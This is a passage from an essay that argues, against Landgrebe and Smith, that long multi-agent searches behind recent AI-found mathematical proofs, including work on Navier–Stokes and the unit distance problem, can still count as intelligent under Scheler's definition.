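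Landgrebe and Smith are right that a good record in one set of conditions doesn't guarantee one in another. But counting accidents in roadworks separately would show whether self-driving cars do worse there. If they do, the remedy may be to improve the cars or to keep them out of roadworks. Keeping them out would make the cars safer but no better at handling roadworks. A person who can drive only where the road is clear has a more limited skill than one who can follow a police officer's hand signals around a closed lane.

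### Whether a long search can be intelligent

Even if Landgrebe and Smith accept that the proofs are new, they could still deny that finding them took intelligence, because Scheler's definition requires a sudden and fitting response without trial and error. The work on Navier–Stokes was not sudden. The agents worked for 88 hours, which would come to about 100 years of continuous work if all 10,000 had been busy throughout. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison calculates that the output for all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, and Navier–Stokes accounted for a little under half of that output.

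The unit distance proof is harder to classify. The model produced it in one go, but Shankar says that its chain of thought goes quickly through a vast array of ideas before reaching the crucial one, which it then develops methodically. Whether this is trial and error depends on whether considering an idea counts as trying it. A babysitter who considers butter and soap before she fetches the cooking oil has tried nothing on the boy's head, and Scheler would presumably still call her intelligent. If we apply the same standard to the model, the unit distance proof passes.

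Other systems' attempts are more visible. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked on the unit distance problem, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The agents worked through 15 rounds, and each round inherited the partial results, objections and failed attempts of the earlier ones, which is clearly trial and error by Scheler's definition. They arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model.

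Mathematicians also search by building on their own failures. Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year before their breakthrough in August. Tsimerman tried an approach, failed and gave up. If a definition of intelligence excludes this kind of search, it wrongly excludes almost all human research.

A more reasonable worry behind the definition is that a machine might succeed by luck if it makes enough attempts. Gowers says he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened.

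His idea of hints gives a rough way to check. Suppose that each hint answers a yes-or-no question, and that a proof needs k of them. Somebody without the hints would have 2ᵏ possible lists of answers to try. Ten thousand agents who each tried a different list could cover about 13 questions, and if each had time to try 1,000 lists, they could cover about 23. OpenAI's staff used this advantage when they set some agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't, since nobody had to guess which was true. But a proof that took 40 such guesses would need about a trillion attempts, so adding agents soon stops helping, and the agents have to recognise which ideas are promising.

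The calculation is crude, because real hints aren't equally surprising and some agents were repeating one another's work. Staff also supplied some guidance when they passed insights between groups. Even so, the calculation makes blind luck an unlikely explanation for a proof that took so many dependent steps. Unlike the burglar, who learns nothing from a wrong combination, the agents used the Euler proof and their own partial results to decide what to try next.

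If the question is only whether a machine can solve the problem, the length of the search matters for a more practical reason, which is that some answers are needed quickly. A mathematician who wants to know whether the equations can break down can wait 88 hours, but someone whose toddler is heading for the road needs an answer in about two seconds, too soon for 10,000 agents exchanging messages to help.
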